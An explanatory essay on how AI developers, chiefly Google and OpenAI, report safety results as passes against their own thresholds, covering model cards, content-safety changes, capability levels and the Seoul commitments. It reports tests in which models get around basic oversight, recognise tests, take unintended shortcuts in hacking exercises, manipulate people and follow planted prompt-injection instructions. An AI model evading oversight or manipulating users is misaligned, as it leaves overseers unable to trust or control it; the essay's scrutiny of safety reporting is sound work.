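# AI safety results reported as passes against a company's own thresholds: what they tell readers

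## What a threshold statement is and where the practice came from

Companies that develop AI models test them for safety before release and publish some of the results. Often they publish only how a result compares with a limit the company set for itself, without the underlying number. A threshold statement is a claim that a result falls on the acceptable side of the developer's own limit. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which accompanied what was then Google's most advanced model for complex tasks, contains a typical example. The card reports that the model "satisfied required launch thresholds" in child safety tests.

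A reader learns from this sentence that Google tests for child safety, that it requires a certain result before release, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved that result. Google adds that expert teams developed the thresholds, and it puts the sentence under the heading of human red teaming, in which specialists from outside the model's development team try to provoke bad output. "Launch" means release. According to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, approves each model before it is released. But the reader does not learn how many prompts the testers tried, how many drew a forbidden answer, or how many forbidden answers Google would have tolerated. Depending on the limit, Google could have reported the same result for a model that failed once in a hundred thousand attempts or once in fifty.

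### Four ways to report one result

In an invented example, a developer sends a new model 2,000 prompts, each written to elicit output the developer forbids, and the model fails on 12. The previous model failed on 18 of the same prompts. The developer allows a model to fail on at most 1% of the prompts, or 20. The developer can report this result in four forms.

| Form | Published sentence | What the reader cannot work out |
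|---|---|---|
| Absolute rate | "The model failed on 12 of 2,000 prompts (0.6%)." | Whether the developer thinks 0.6% good enough |
| Relative change | "Failures fell by 0.3 percentage points from the previous model." | Either model's own failure rate |
| Pass or fail | "The model satisfied the launch threshold." | The failure rate and the limit |
| Capability level | "The model did not reach Level 1." | The test result, and how the developer turned it into a level |

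The absolute rate is the share of test cases in which the model failed, given with its denominator. Readers who have this rate for both models and know the limit can work out the change and whether the new model passed, but they can't work out the rates from the change and the pass alone. In a test of 2,000 prompts, a fall of 0.3 percentage points is six fewer failures, which could be a drop from 606 to 600 or from 18 to 12. In the first case, the new model still fails three times in ten. In the second, the developer could also report a fall of one third, which is equally true but sounds much more impressive.

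A pass also hides the number of failures, since the developer reports anything from 0 to 20 in the same sentence. The previous model passed with 18, so the developer gets no credit for the improvement to 12. If the next model fails on 20 prompts, two thirds more than today's model, it will also pass, and nobody outside the company will see the decline. Readers can tell that the model failed on at most 20 of the 2,000 prompts only if the developer publishes the 1% limit along with the word "satisfied".

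Suppose also that the 2,000 prompts ask for help in making a weapon, and that the 12 "failures" are answers a weapon-maker could use. The developer has defined a capability level, Level 1, in words as the ability to give a novice significant help, and has decided that a model with 20 or fewer useful answers lacks that ability. The sentence "did not reach Level 1" is then a claim about what novices could do with the model, and the 12 answers are only evidence for it. Someone had to judge that 12 useful answers add up to little help, and that judgement might be wrong if the 12 cover the hardest steps.

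### Two rulebooks, two meanings of "threshold"

Threshold statements appear in documents that go by several names. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, Google publishes model cards, and Meta called its 2026 document on the model Muse Spark a safety and preparedness report. Here, "system card" means any document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety decisions.

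The card draws on two sets of rules, a content policy and a safety framework. A content policy lists the output that a developer does not want its models to produce. Google's list, as printed in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), covers child sexual abuse and exploitation, hate speech, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide, harassment, sexually explicit material, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. A safety framework covers rarer and much larger harms. It names severe risks, describes levels of dangerous ability, and states what the developer will do when a model reaches one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a framework in December 2025, nine of which used capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety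 Framework* calls these levels Critical Capability Levels and leaves risks outside its scope to Google's other safety practices. So Google applies its content policy when it reports on child safety, and its framework when it reports on biological weapons a few lines further down the same card.

Each set of rules has its own tests. A content-safety evaluation measures how often a model produces output that the content policy forbids. Its threshold is the highest failure rate allowed, and a launch threshold is the result the developer requires before release. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model *could* help with severe harm, for instance by breaking into a computer network. Its threshold is a level of ability, and a model that crosses it may still be released. *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum,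 describes thresholds as the points at which a model's potential risks call for closer inspection and sometimes stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, allows the company to deploy a model with "High" capability once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The residual risk is the risk the developer judges to remain after those safeguards.

For each danger, Google sets a Critical Capability Level and, well below it, an alert threshold that serves as an early warning. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model developed before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. In one set of hacking exercises, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 of 76 easy tasks, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google concluded that the model had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. It announced more frequent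 tests and faster work on mitigations, and kept the model available.

The two families also treat refusals differently. In a content-safety evaluation, a model that declines a harmful request has done what the developer wanted. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a refusal can hide what the tester wants to measure, which is what the model could do for someone who got past it. Developers therefore try to draw out the most a model can do, through better prompts, tools, extra computation or the removal of safeguards. This is called elicitation. If the model still scores below the threshold, the developer may conclude that it lacks the ability, a conclusion called a rule-out. A score below the threshold is thus evidence about the model's conduct in the first kind of evaluation and about its ability in the second. For example, a model that knows a great deal of dangerous chemistry but reliably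 declines to share it would pass the content test and could still cross the capability threshold.

### From model cards to the Seoul commitments

The system card descends from the model card, which had rather different aims. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) suggested that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. Most of the researchers worked at Google, and they presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. They had in mind face-recognition systems that failed on darker-skinned women, a flaw discovered only once the systems were in use. They asked developers for "detailed evaluation numbers", broken down by group and by condition, and gave two worked examples, a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. Their template includes a line for "decision thresholds", but there the phrase means the score at which a classifier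 attaches a label, not a condition for releasing the model.

A general-purpose chatbot is harder to summarize than a smile detector, so the documents describing models grew longer. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compares eight release documents and credits OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 with helping to establish the newer type. That card relied on examples of bad output and descriptions of countermeasures. By the time of GPT-4o, a year later, OpenAI was publishing scorecards. It rated the model's overall risk "medium" because the highest score in any category, for persuasion, was medium. Over the same years, companies also came to need the card to justify releasing a model, and a verdict is more useful for that than a table of results.

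The thresholds came from safety frameworks, a concept METR introduced in 2023. Anthropic published the first such framework that September. Governments had meanwhile begun to collect promises about reporting. In July 2023, Google and other companies pledged at the White House to publish reports on their most powerful new models. Nolan and Kahn (2025) write in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that those reports were to include safety evaluations, with results on dangerous capabilities only to the extent that disclosing them was responsible.

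The two strands came together at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed voluntary commitments. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, is still the fullest international statement of what companies have promised to do about thresholds. Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, to explain how it had chosen them, and to check whether a model had breached them, including by "monitoring how close a model or system is to such a breach". If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold.

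The companies promised public transparency about all these steps, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They also promised to share what they withheld with trusted actors such as their home governments. On a generous reading, the promise of transparency covers how far a model is from the limit, which a pass reported alone leaves out. But each company judges when the exception applies, so one that considers its scores sensitive can publish only the pass without breaking the promise.

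### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The commitments had their first prominent public test in the spring of 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a system card and soon opened it to all users of its free service. Asked about the missing card, Gemini's head of product said that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that a card would follow when the model went into full production. The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model. Fortune counted six pages and TIME counted eight, with only a brief section on safety tests. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that he suspected Google had not finished testing when it released the model, and that the company called any suggestion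 of a broken promise "inaccurate".

On 28 April Google updated the card with a 17-page document that gave results for specific evaluations and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming any. Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims, became a main point of the dispute. In August sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of "a failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model, but it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after the release.

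Whether Google broke its commitments depends on how strictly one reads them. The Seoul signatories accepted a deadline for publishing their frameworks but none for reporting on individual models, so a model card published three weeks late violates the intent of the commitments more clearly than their wording. The parliamentarians had a stronger case on outside testing. Google had promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing its models, but for months it told the public only about a group it did not name.

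Neither side paid much attention to the form of the results. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) lists the letter's demands as a clear definition of deployment, a fixed timetable for reports, and the names of the testers with the dates of their work. None of these would require Google to publish a failure rate or a limit. In the version of the card dated 9 May 2025, Google gave raw counts for its hacking exercises, but for content safety it gave only changes from an older model and the phrase "low violation rates". The complaint about thresholds themselves has outlasted the dispute. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) were still asking OpenAI to make the thresholds in its framework measurable.

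### From behaviour to published sentence

Samadi finds that system cards are strongest where an outsider can reconstruct how the developer got from its measurements to its claims. For a threshold statement, that process has six steps, illustrated below with the invented developer and its 2,000 prompts.

1. Behaviour: what the model does when real people use it, in conversations that the developer has mostly never seen.
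2. Test score: 12 failures in 2,000. The figure depends on who wrote the prompts, how hard they pushed, and who or what decided that an answer counted as a failure.
3. Limit: 1%. Someone at the company chose it, for reasons that may or may not appear in print, and can change it.
4. Comparison: 0.6% is less than 1%. This is simple arithmetic, unless the score is so close to the limit that another 2,000 prompts might have reversed the result.
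5. Judgement: the company decides that the comparison, together with whatever else it knows, is good enough for release.
6. Published sentence: "The model satisfied required launch thresholds."

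## Content-safety results given as changes and passes

In the content-safety part of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google reports five changes from the previous model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, and one pass, for child safety, but no failure rate or limit. The changes come from automated tests that Google ran during development. The right-hand column of this table describes each change in words.

| Test | Change from Gemini 3.0 Pro | In words |
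|---|---|---|
| Text to text safety | +0.10% (non-egregious) | Slightly more forbidden answers to written prompts |
| Multilingual safety | +0.11% (non-egregious) | Slightly more forbidden answers across several languages |
| Image to text safety | -0.33% | Fewer forbidden answers to prompts with images |
| Tone | +0.02% | Refusals very slightly more objective in tone |
| Unjustified refusals | -0.08% | Slightly fewer refusals of borderline prompts that the model could have answered safely |

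### Signs, colours and percentages

Readers of the card have to work out for themselves what the signs in the right-hand column mean. A plus is an improvement for tone, as a footnote confirms, but a regression for the other four tests. Google nevertheless describes all the figures as an "increase or decrease in performance". It marks improvements in green and regressions in red, so anyone who prints the card in black and white, or has software read it aloud, can't see which changes are good. They can still infer the direction for the four tests from the word "non-egregious", which Google would be unlikely to use for an improvement, and from two later cards, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), which print "Lower is better" beside the same tests.

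Readers can also misread the percent sign. Google calls the changes "absolute", which means they are percentage points, so a rise of 0.10% from a failure rate of 2% gives 2.10%, not 2.002%. The two Flash cards avoid the confusion by writing "pp" for percentage points.

Readers can easily confuse a percentage increase with an increase in percentage points. OECD's *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an AI-written entry in a monitor of AI incidents, states that Gemini 2.5 Flash "generates 4.1% more unsafe text" than its predecessor. In ordinary English, that means 1,041 unsafe answers for every 1,000 before. If Google was counting in percentage points, as in its later cards, the increase could have been far larger. For example, a model that used to fail on 2% of the prompts would now fail on 6.1%, about three times as many. The difference mattered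 to parents because Google was about to open Gemini to children under 13, but they couldn't have worked out how large the increase was without the earlier model's failure rate.

### Why the starting rate matters

The starting rate, or base rate, is also missing for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A rise of 0.10 percentage points would double the failure rate if Gemini 3.0 Pro failed on 0.1% of the written prompts, increase it by a tenth if it failed on 1%, and by a hundredth if it failed on 10%. In all three cases, the new model gives one more forbidden answer per thousand test prompts. Readers can therefore see how much worse the new model did on this test, but the change is of little use to a school deciding whether to give the model to its pupils, because the total could be 2 forbidden answers per thousand or 101.

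If the scores are the share of answers graded as breaking the policy, readers can work out a minimum failure rate from each change. A rate can't be lower than zero, so if it fell by some number of points, the older model must have failed at least that often, and if it rose, the newer model must fail at least that often. Small changes reveal almost nothing this way. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, readers learn only that it fails on at least 0.10% of the written prompts. Large changes are more informative. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reported a fall of 10.4 points in text failures from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had offered to the public for months, must therefore have failed on more than one in ten of those prompts, at least as the automated grader counted. In May 2025, Google's card for a preview of that model had described "low violation rates". That may have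 been true of the tests Google was using then, which it had revised by November.

The same kind of arithmetic gives a minimum size for the text test. If the grader marks each answer as a pass or a failure, and both models answer the same prompts, the smallest possible change is one failure. A rise of 0.10 points therefore requires a test of at least about a thousand answers. If the test is no larger than that, the whole rise comes from a single answer, which could easily be chance. Google writes that it expects "variation" in its automated results but doesn't say how much. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether any of the five changes is real.

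### How Google sums up the changes

Above the table, Google concludes that Gemini 3.1 Pro "outperforms" Gemini 3.0 Pro "across both safety and tone", although two of the three safety tests got worse. The conclusion holds if the improvement on images outweighs the two losses. A plain average of the three changes shows failures falling by 0.04 points, but Google doesn't explain how it weighed them. A few lines later it calls the results "consistent" with those of the older model, and under human red teaming it calls the two models' safety performance "similar". These milder descriptions fit the figures better. In his blog post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the everyday safety numbers "a wash".

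The wording looks stranger across several cards. The figures below are changes in percentage points, and a plus sign means more failures or more unjustified refusals.

| New model and comparison | Text | Multilingual | Image | Unjustified refusals | Google's overall verdict on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, against 2.5 Pro | -10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 | +3.7 | "outperforms" |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, against 3.0 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | -0.33 | -0.08 | "outperforms" |
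| Gemini 3.7 Flash, against 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | -0.48 | no change | +0.84 | "performs similarly" |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, against 3.7 Flash | -0.4 | +5.4 | 0.0 | +1.1 | "performs similarly" |

Google called Gemini 3.1 Pro better because failures fell by a third of a percentage point in one test. When text failures rose by more than a full point in Gemini 3.7 Flash, it called the models similar. In the 3.8 Flash card, Google acknowledged that safety in languages other than English had "regressed slightly", but failures rose by 5.4 points. A rise that large means the model fails on at least one in nineteen of the multilingual prompts. Whether the rise is slight depends on the older model's failure rate, since "slightly" is defensible for a rise from 40% to 45.4%, but a rise from 2% to 7.4% would nearly quadruple the failures.

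The column for refusals matters because a developer can always reduce forbidden answers by accepting more unjustified refusals, or the reverse. A model that declined every request would never break the content policy but would be useless. Gemini 3 Pro gave far fewer forbidden text answers than its predecessor but also refused more borderline prompts that it could have answered safely, so part of its gain may be caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro moved very slightly the other way on text. Gemini 3.8 Flash got worse on both its multilingual and refusal tests, which a trade-off between the two errors can't explain. Google writes in all four cards that unjustified refusals are low, again without giving a rate.

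### "Non-egregious" and the manual review

Google labels both increases in forbidden answers for Gemini 3.1 Pro "non-egregious," a term that describes severity. A crude insult and detailed encouragement to commit suicide can both break the content policy, but presumably only the encouragement would count as egregious. Google doesn't define the term and hasn't used it consistently. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, it also applied the term to the increase in unjustified refusals, which contain no dangerous material.

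Because automated results vary, Google bases the label on a manual review of the answers that the software flagged. The reviewers found that the losses were "overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious". A false positive is an acceptable answer flagged by mistake.

The review makes the results more believable than the raw scores alone, since automated graders make mistakes. But Google reports false positives and mild violations together, although only false positives reduce the number of failures. It could therefore use the same sentence to describe very different failure rates. Suppose staff read 100 flagged answers and find 60 false positives, 38 mild violations and 2 egregious ones. The true number of failures is then 40, less than half of what the software counted. If they instead find 5 false positives, 93 mild violations and 2 egregious ones, the true number is 95,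 and the software was nearly right.

Both cases also leave 2 egregious answers. "Overwhelmingly" allows for exceptions, and Google doesn't report whether there were any. The Gemini 3.8 Flash card uses the same sentence, but there could be more exceptions in its case. In a test of 10,000 prompts, a rise of 5.4 points would mean 540 more flagged answers. If 99% of them were mistaken flags or mild violations, about five would still be egregious.

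Reviewers who check only flagged answers can find those that the software flagged wrongly, but not the forbidden answers that it missed. Google acknowledges both kinds of error and says it keeps refining its tests to reduce them.

### Why changes from successive cards do not add up

That refinement makes it harder for readers to compare results across cards. In each of the four cards, Google warns that it computed the results with improved evaluations and that they are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards. Google revises the prompts as well as the grading.

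The warning rules out adding up a series of changes, which is the most natural way to use them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reports a fall of 1.35 points in text failures from Gemini 3.5 Flash. The cards for 3.7 and 3.8 Flash then report a rise of 1.17 points and a fall of 0.4. The changes add up to a fall of 0.58 points, but Gemini 3.8 Flash may not be safer than Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Adding up changes measured on different tests can mislead readers. In an invented example, model A fails on 5% of the prompts in an old test and its successor B fails on 4%, so the developer reports a fall of one point. The developer then replaces the easier prompts with harder ones. On the new test, B fails on 9% and its successor C on 9.5%, so the developer reports a rise of half a point. The sum of the two changes suggests that C is half a point safer than A. But nobody has run A on the new test. B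 may have done better than A only on the prompts that the developer dropped, and A might fail on only 8% of the new ones. C would then be 1.5 points worse than A, even though the developer had reported both changes correctly.

The same problem affects the Pro models. Failures on images rose by 3.1 points with Gemini 3 Pro and fell by 0.33 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The fall is about a tenth of the rise, but because the test was revised, Google could have undone much more or much less of the increase than that.

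Google is right to improve its tests and warn readers, but it could also let them follow its models over time. To report a change on a revised test, it needs the older model's result on that test, so it has both models' failure rates when it writes the card. If it published them, the reader in the example would see B fail on 4% of the old prompts and 9% of the new ones, and would know that the test had become harder, which the changes alone don't show.

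### The child-safety pass

For child safety, Google reports only that the model passed, without giving the failure rate, the limit, the margin or the number of prompts. Google says expert teams developed the limits to protect children online and to meet its commitments to child safety across its models and products, but it doesn't name the teams. It uses the plural, "thresholds", but doesn't explain whether there are separate limits for, say, sexual content and grooming, or for text and images. It also doesn't mention whether an earlier version failed and had to be retrained.

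Google is still making a substantial claim, which an auditor, a court or a former employee could disprove by showing that the model had failed or that no such limits existed. "Similar safety performance" would be much harder to disprove.

A pass also protects better against slow decline than a comparison with the last model does. Suppose each new model's failure rate is 0.3 points higher than the last one's, and the developer calls each pair similar. After ten models the failure rate has risen by 3 points, even though every card was reasonable. A fixed limit would stop the decline at some point, but only if the developer doesn't change the limit, and readers can't check that while the limit is secret.

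However, the pass adds little to what a reader could have guessed. If Google really requires the result before launch, every model it launches has achieved it. The sentence reporting the pass is identical, apart from the model's name, in the cards for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Readers learn from it mainly that the requirement exists, which they knew after the first card. It can't help a parent choose between two Gemini models, since both passed. It also doesn't show how widely Google defines child safety. That matters because Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, reports that Gemini's version for teenagers regularly misses warning signs of mental illness.

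### Gemini 4 Argon and the choice of comparison

Google kept the practice for its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, but published far more about the model in other respects. The model card is 14 pages long, and a separate document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), is 217. More than a third of the report covers frontier safety, the severe risks included in Google's safety framework.

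Mowshowitz (2026) read both documents for his blog and praised the length of the report. He summed up the card's scores for safety, tone and refusals as "number is better", and noted that the red-team results once again "satisfied required launch thresholds", wording that he said "does not make me feel great". In the longer report, he often found scores he had no way to interpret.

His most specific complaint is that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.1 Pro on some measures and with Gemini 3.8 Flash on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. He says the clearest case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

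Such a switch can be very effective, as another invented example shows.

| Failure rate | Gemini-like Pro model | Gemini-like Flash model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering the user | 9% | 5% | 7% |
| Inventing facts | 3% | 8% | 5% |

A developer can report two improvements if it compares its new model's flattery rate with the older Pro model's and its rate of invented facts with the older Flash model's. If it swapped the two older models, it would have to report that both rates got worse. All four statements are true. The choice of comparison would make no difference if the developer published all three models' rates, or compared the new model with both older ones on every measure.

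Google uses more than one model for comparison. According to Mowshowitz's account of the report's summary, Argon is better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at avoiding forbidden content, while Google claims elsewhere that Argon outperforms Gemini 3.8 Flash "on all tests". Before Argon, Google DeepMind also mixed comparisons in the Gemini 3.8 Flash card, where it compared the model with 3.7 Flash on its content policies but with 3.1 Pro on problems outside those policies. That card's footnote on tone names Gemini 3 Flash, though the column heading names 3.7 Flash. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card has a similar mismatch, with 3.0 Pro in the heading and 2.5 Pro in the footnote. These footnotes look left over from earlier cards, but they make it somewhat unclear which models Google used as the baseline for the tone scores.

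It is harder to show that Google picked its comparisons to make Argon win. Both models are reasonable choices, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the previous model in the more powerful line and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a month old, was the most recent release. Different teams may have tested against different models for practical reasons. But that explanation is less likely if the choice always favours the new model, as Mowshowitz reports. Google could settle the matter by publishing the missing comparisons.

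Google does give absolute rates for some results. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a report on an Italian news site, says that in Google's tests the model followed hidden instructions in only 0.7% of cases. These are commands that an attacker plants in a web page, an email or a piece of code, hoping that an AI model will read and follow them. A business that plans to let Argon read its email can estimate from this rate that about 7 of every 1,000 such attacks would succeed, if they resembled the ones in the test. Readers can't make even this rough an estimate from Google's statements about forbidden content.

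### OpenAI's verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also summarizes results as a verdict. It calls the company's flagship model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no figures for this claim and refers readers to the full system card. "Significantly" could mean that the difference is large, or only that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

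The overview is more helpful on two points that Google's table leaves open. OpenAI says that some of the difficult requests came from real use of its products and others from human testers who were trying to make the model misbehave. It also reports the two kinds of error together, claiming that Astra is a "Pareto improvement" on safe handling of unsafe requests and avoidance of needless refusals. This means that the model got better on at least one of these measures without getting worse on the other. If the claim is correct, OpenAI didn't make Astra safer by having it refuse more harmless requests. Gemini 3 Pro would not fit that description, because it gave fewer forbidden text answers but more unjustified refusals. A Pareto improvement can still be tiny, and it can start from a poor level.

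Google states in its card that its models met a threshold for young users, which doesn't show whether the new model is better than the last. OpenAI states in its overview that Astra applies age-appropriate boundaries "more consistently" to users under 18 than before, but not whether the new model is good enough by any standard, including OpenAI's own.

OpenAI is also more open about corrections. Google warns that it may update its cards, and Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, gives a date for nearly every one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a change log describing the company's changes. Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded its description of the limitations of its alignment tests, which examine whether the model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI now cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and asks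 readers to weigh the results alongside the remaining failures and signs that the model can recognize a test.

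## Dangerous-capability results given as levels

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the developer has to infer from a test score what an attacker could do with the model. This takes more steps and much more judgement than counting forbidden answers.

The frontier-safety table in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card shows little more than the result of this process. It lists five kinds of severe risk, with "not reached" beside the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for each. Readers have to look for the method in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a 25-page document about the previous model.

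### From a threat model to a verdict

Google starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could contribute to severe harm. To find out how much cheaper a model could make a major cyberattack, it studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years. One or two experts estimated what each phase of an attack had cost the attackers, and Google estimated how much of that phase AI could foreseeably automate.

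Google derives the capability level from the threat model, as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause the harm. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, Musheno compares such a threshold to a gate beyond which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor.

Google defines its levels in words. A model reaches the first cyber level if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is how much more attackers can do with the model than without it. Measuring this directly would require watching real attackers, so Google uses tests instead. For Gemini 3 Pro, it concentrated on the 12 hardest of 50 hacking exercises it had developed with an outside partner. The model had 75 attempts at each exercise, and Google counted it as solved if at least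 one worked.

If the result crosses the alert threshold, Google tests the model further, and cybersecurity experts review the results and decide whether the model has reached the level. They allow a margin for the limits of the threat model and the tests. If they can't rule out that the model has reached the level, Google labels it "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. Google decides whether to launch the model through what it calls its "internal decision making processes".

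### Google's table for Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, shortened, look like this.

| Domain | Published result | Alert threshold | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Description only | Not reached | Not reached |
| Cyberattacks | "Increase" from Gemini 3 Pro, no score | Reached | Not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | Largest odds ratio 3.6, same as Gemini 3 Pro | Not reached | Not reached |
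| Machine-learning research | 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro | Not reached | Not reached |
| Misalignment | Almost 100% on three challenges, inconsistent on others | Not reached | Not reached |

The research score comes from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. A score of 1 matches a solution written by a human, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged above that. In one task, it cut a script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution cut it to 94.

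In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google argued that a model that does badly on RE-Bench is unlikely to speed up AI research much, because the tasks are only a small part of what researchers do. That argument gets weaker as scores rise. Once a model beats the human solutions on a few short tasks, its score is no longer evidence that it can't do a research team's work, though it may still be unable to.

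The verdict therefore depends on the alert threshold, but Google doesn't give its value in the card. The text and captions of the Gemini 3 Pro report don't give the value either, for this domain or any other. Readers can infer only that the threshold is above 1.27, provided that Google uses the same scale and hasn't moved the threshold. Google described Gemini 3 Pro's score as "substantially below" the threshold in November 2025, and the higher score as "beneath" it in February 2026.

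Google could have published the same table whether the threshold was 1.3 or 3. If it is 1.3, Gemini 3 Pro was 0.26 below it and Gemini 3.1 Pro is only 0.03 below, so the next model will very likely cross it. If it is 3, the distance has shrunk from 1.96 to 1.73, and it would take eight more improvements of the same size to cross it.

The gap between the alert threshold and the level matters because Google relies on the threshold for early warning. The warning comes in time only if the gap is larger than the progress models make between regular tests. The research score rose by 0.23 in three months, but outsiders can't compare that rise with the gap because Google publishes neither the threshold nor a score corresponding to the level.

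Google tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation in a study of 610 people recruited online, who either talked to a chatbot or read flashcards with common arguments on a topic. The chatbot had been instructed to win people over to a position and given manipulative techniques it could use. Google then compared how much the two groups changed their beliefs and whether they were willing to donate to a cause or sign a petition.

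An odds ratio of 3.6 means the odds of a change were 3.6 times as high with the chatbot as with the flashcards. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so how many more people change their minds depends on how many would have done so anyway. If 5% of the flashcard readers changed their minds, an odds ratio of 3.6 implies that about 16% of the chatbot users did. If 20% of the readers did, it implies about 47%. Google wrote that Gemini 3 Pro's results "did not near alert thresholds", which presumably still holds, since the largest ratio hasn't changed. But readers don't know whether Google's alert threshold is a ratio of 5 or of 50.

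For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google gives readers only a description of each model, with no score. It described Gemini 3 Pro's information as "accurate and occasionally actionable" and Gemini 3.1 Pro's as "highly accurate and actionable". Google judged that the newer model still fails to give complete enough instructions for critical stages, so the verdict stayed the same. The new wording suggests that the newer model is clearly closer to the level, but readers can't judge how much closer without a score.

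The misalignment tests check whether a model can work out how it is being run and get around basic oversight. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google still placed it below the alert threshold because its other results were uneven. In the earlier report, Google called this domain exploratory and said it had no explicit criteria for acceptable risk there. "Not reached" in this row therefore has less bearing on the release decision than it does in the other rows.

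### The judgement on cyberattacks

Gemini 3 Pro crossed the alert threshold by solving 11 of the 12 hard hacking exercises, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11. Google's experts read the transcripts and counted both as solved because they concluded that the model could probably have solved them without the shortcuts.

Google still judged that Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical level, mainly because it didn't complete any of the 13 exercises in a newer set. Each exercise simulates a whole attack with several stages. Outside testers found that the model was faster than humans at some well-defined tasks but had trouble with hard ones. Google considered these findings consistent with its own results.

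A model that fails at every complete attack probably can't replace a skilled attacker. But Google defined the level by uplift, and its threat model is about the cost of attacks. A model that handles four stages out of five and leaves the fifth to a human could make an attack much cheaper and still score 0 out of 13. Google's experts may have considered partial progress, but Google published only the number of attacks completed, which it called preliminary. It also didn't publish how many of the 13 a model must complete to reach the level.

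Google published even less for Gemini 3.1 Pro, giving no score on either set of exercises. It reported that the model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, that it had done additional testing, and that the model "still does not reach the levels of uplift required". Google could have written the same sentence if the model had completed two of the 13 attacks.

Google reported that Deep Think, a mode in which the model uses more computation for reasoning, did considerably worse than the ordinary mode in the cyber tests after accounting for the cost of computation. Google saw no sign of greater ability even when Deep Think used a lot of computation. This explains why Google based its cyber verdict on both modes, although it used Deep Think for the other four domains.

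### Gemini 4 Argon

Google described its next flagship differently, saying in the summary of its safety report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the first cyber level and the biological part of the first level for weapons. It says the same about a level for stealth and situational awareness, which covers a model's ability to evade human oversight. That level is a Tracked Capability Level, a kind that Google DeepMind (2025) added to its framework in April 2026.

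This sentence is more cautious than "not reached", but it is also vaguer. "Unmitigated" means without safeguards, and a model that is "approaching" a level hasn't necessarily reached it. Read literally, the sentence means that Google hasn't ruled out that the model, without its safeguards, is getting close. The framework's own label, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", would be a stronger admission. Google added safeguards in response, so the practical difference may be small. A reader can't tell from the sentence whether Argon could give an attacker significant help.

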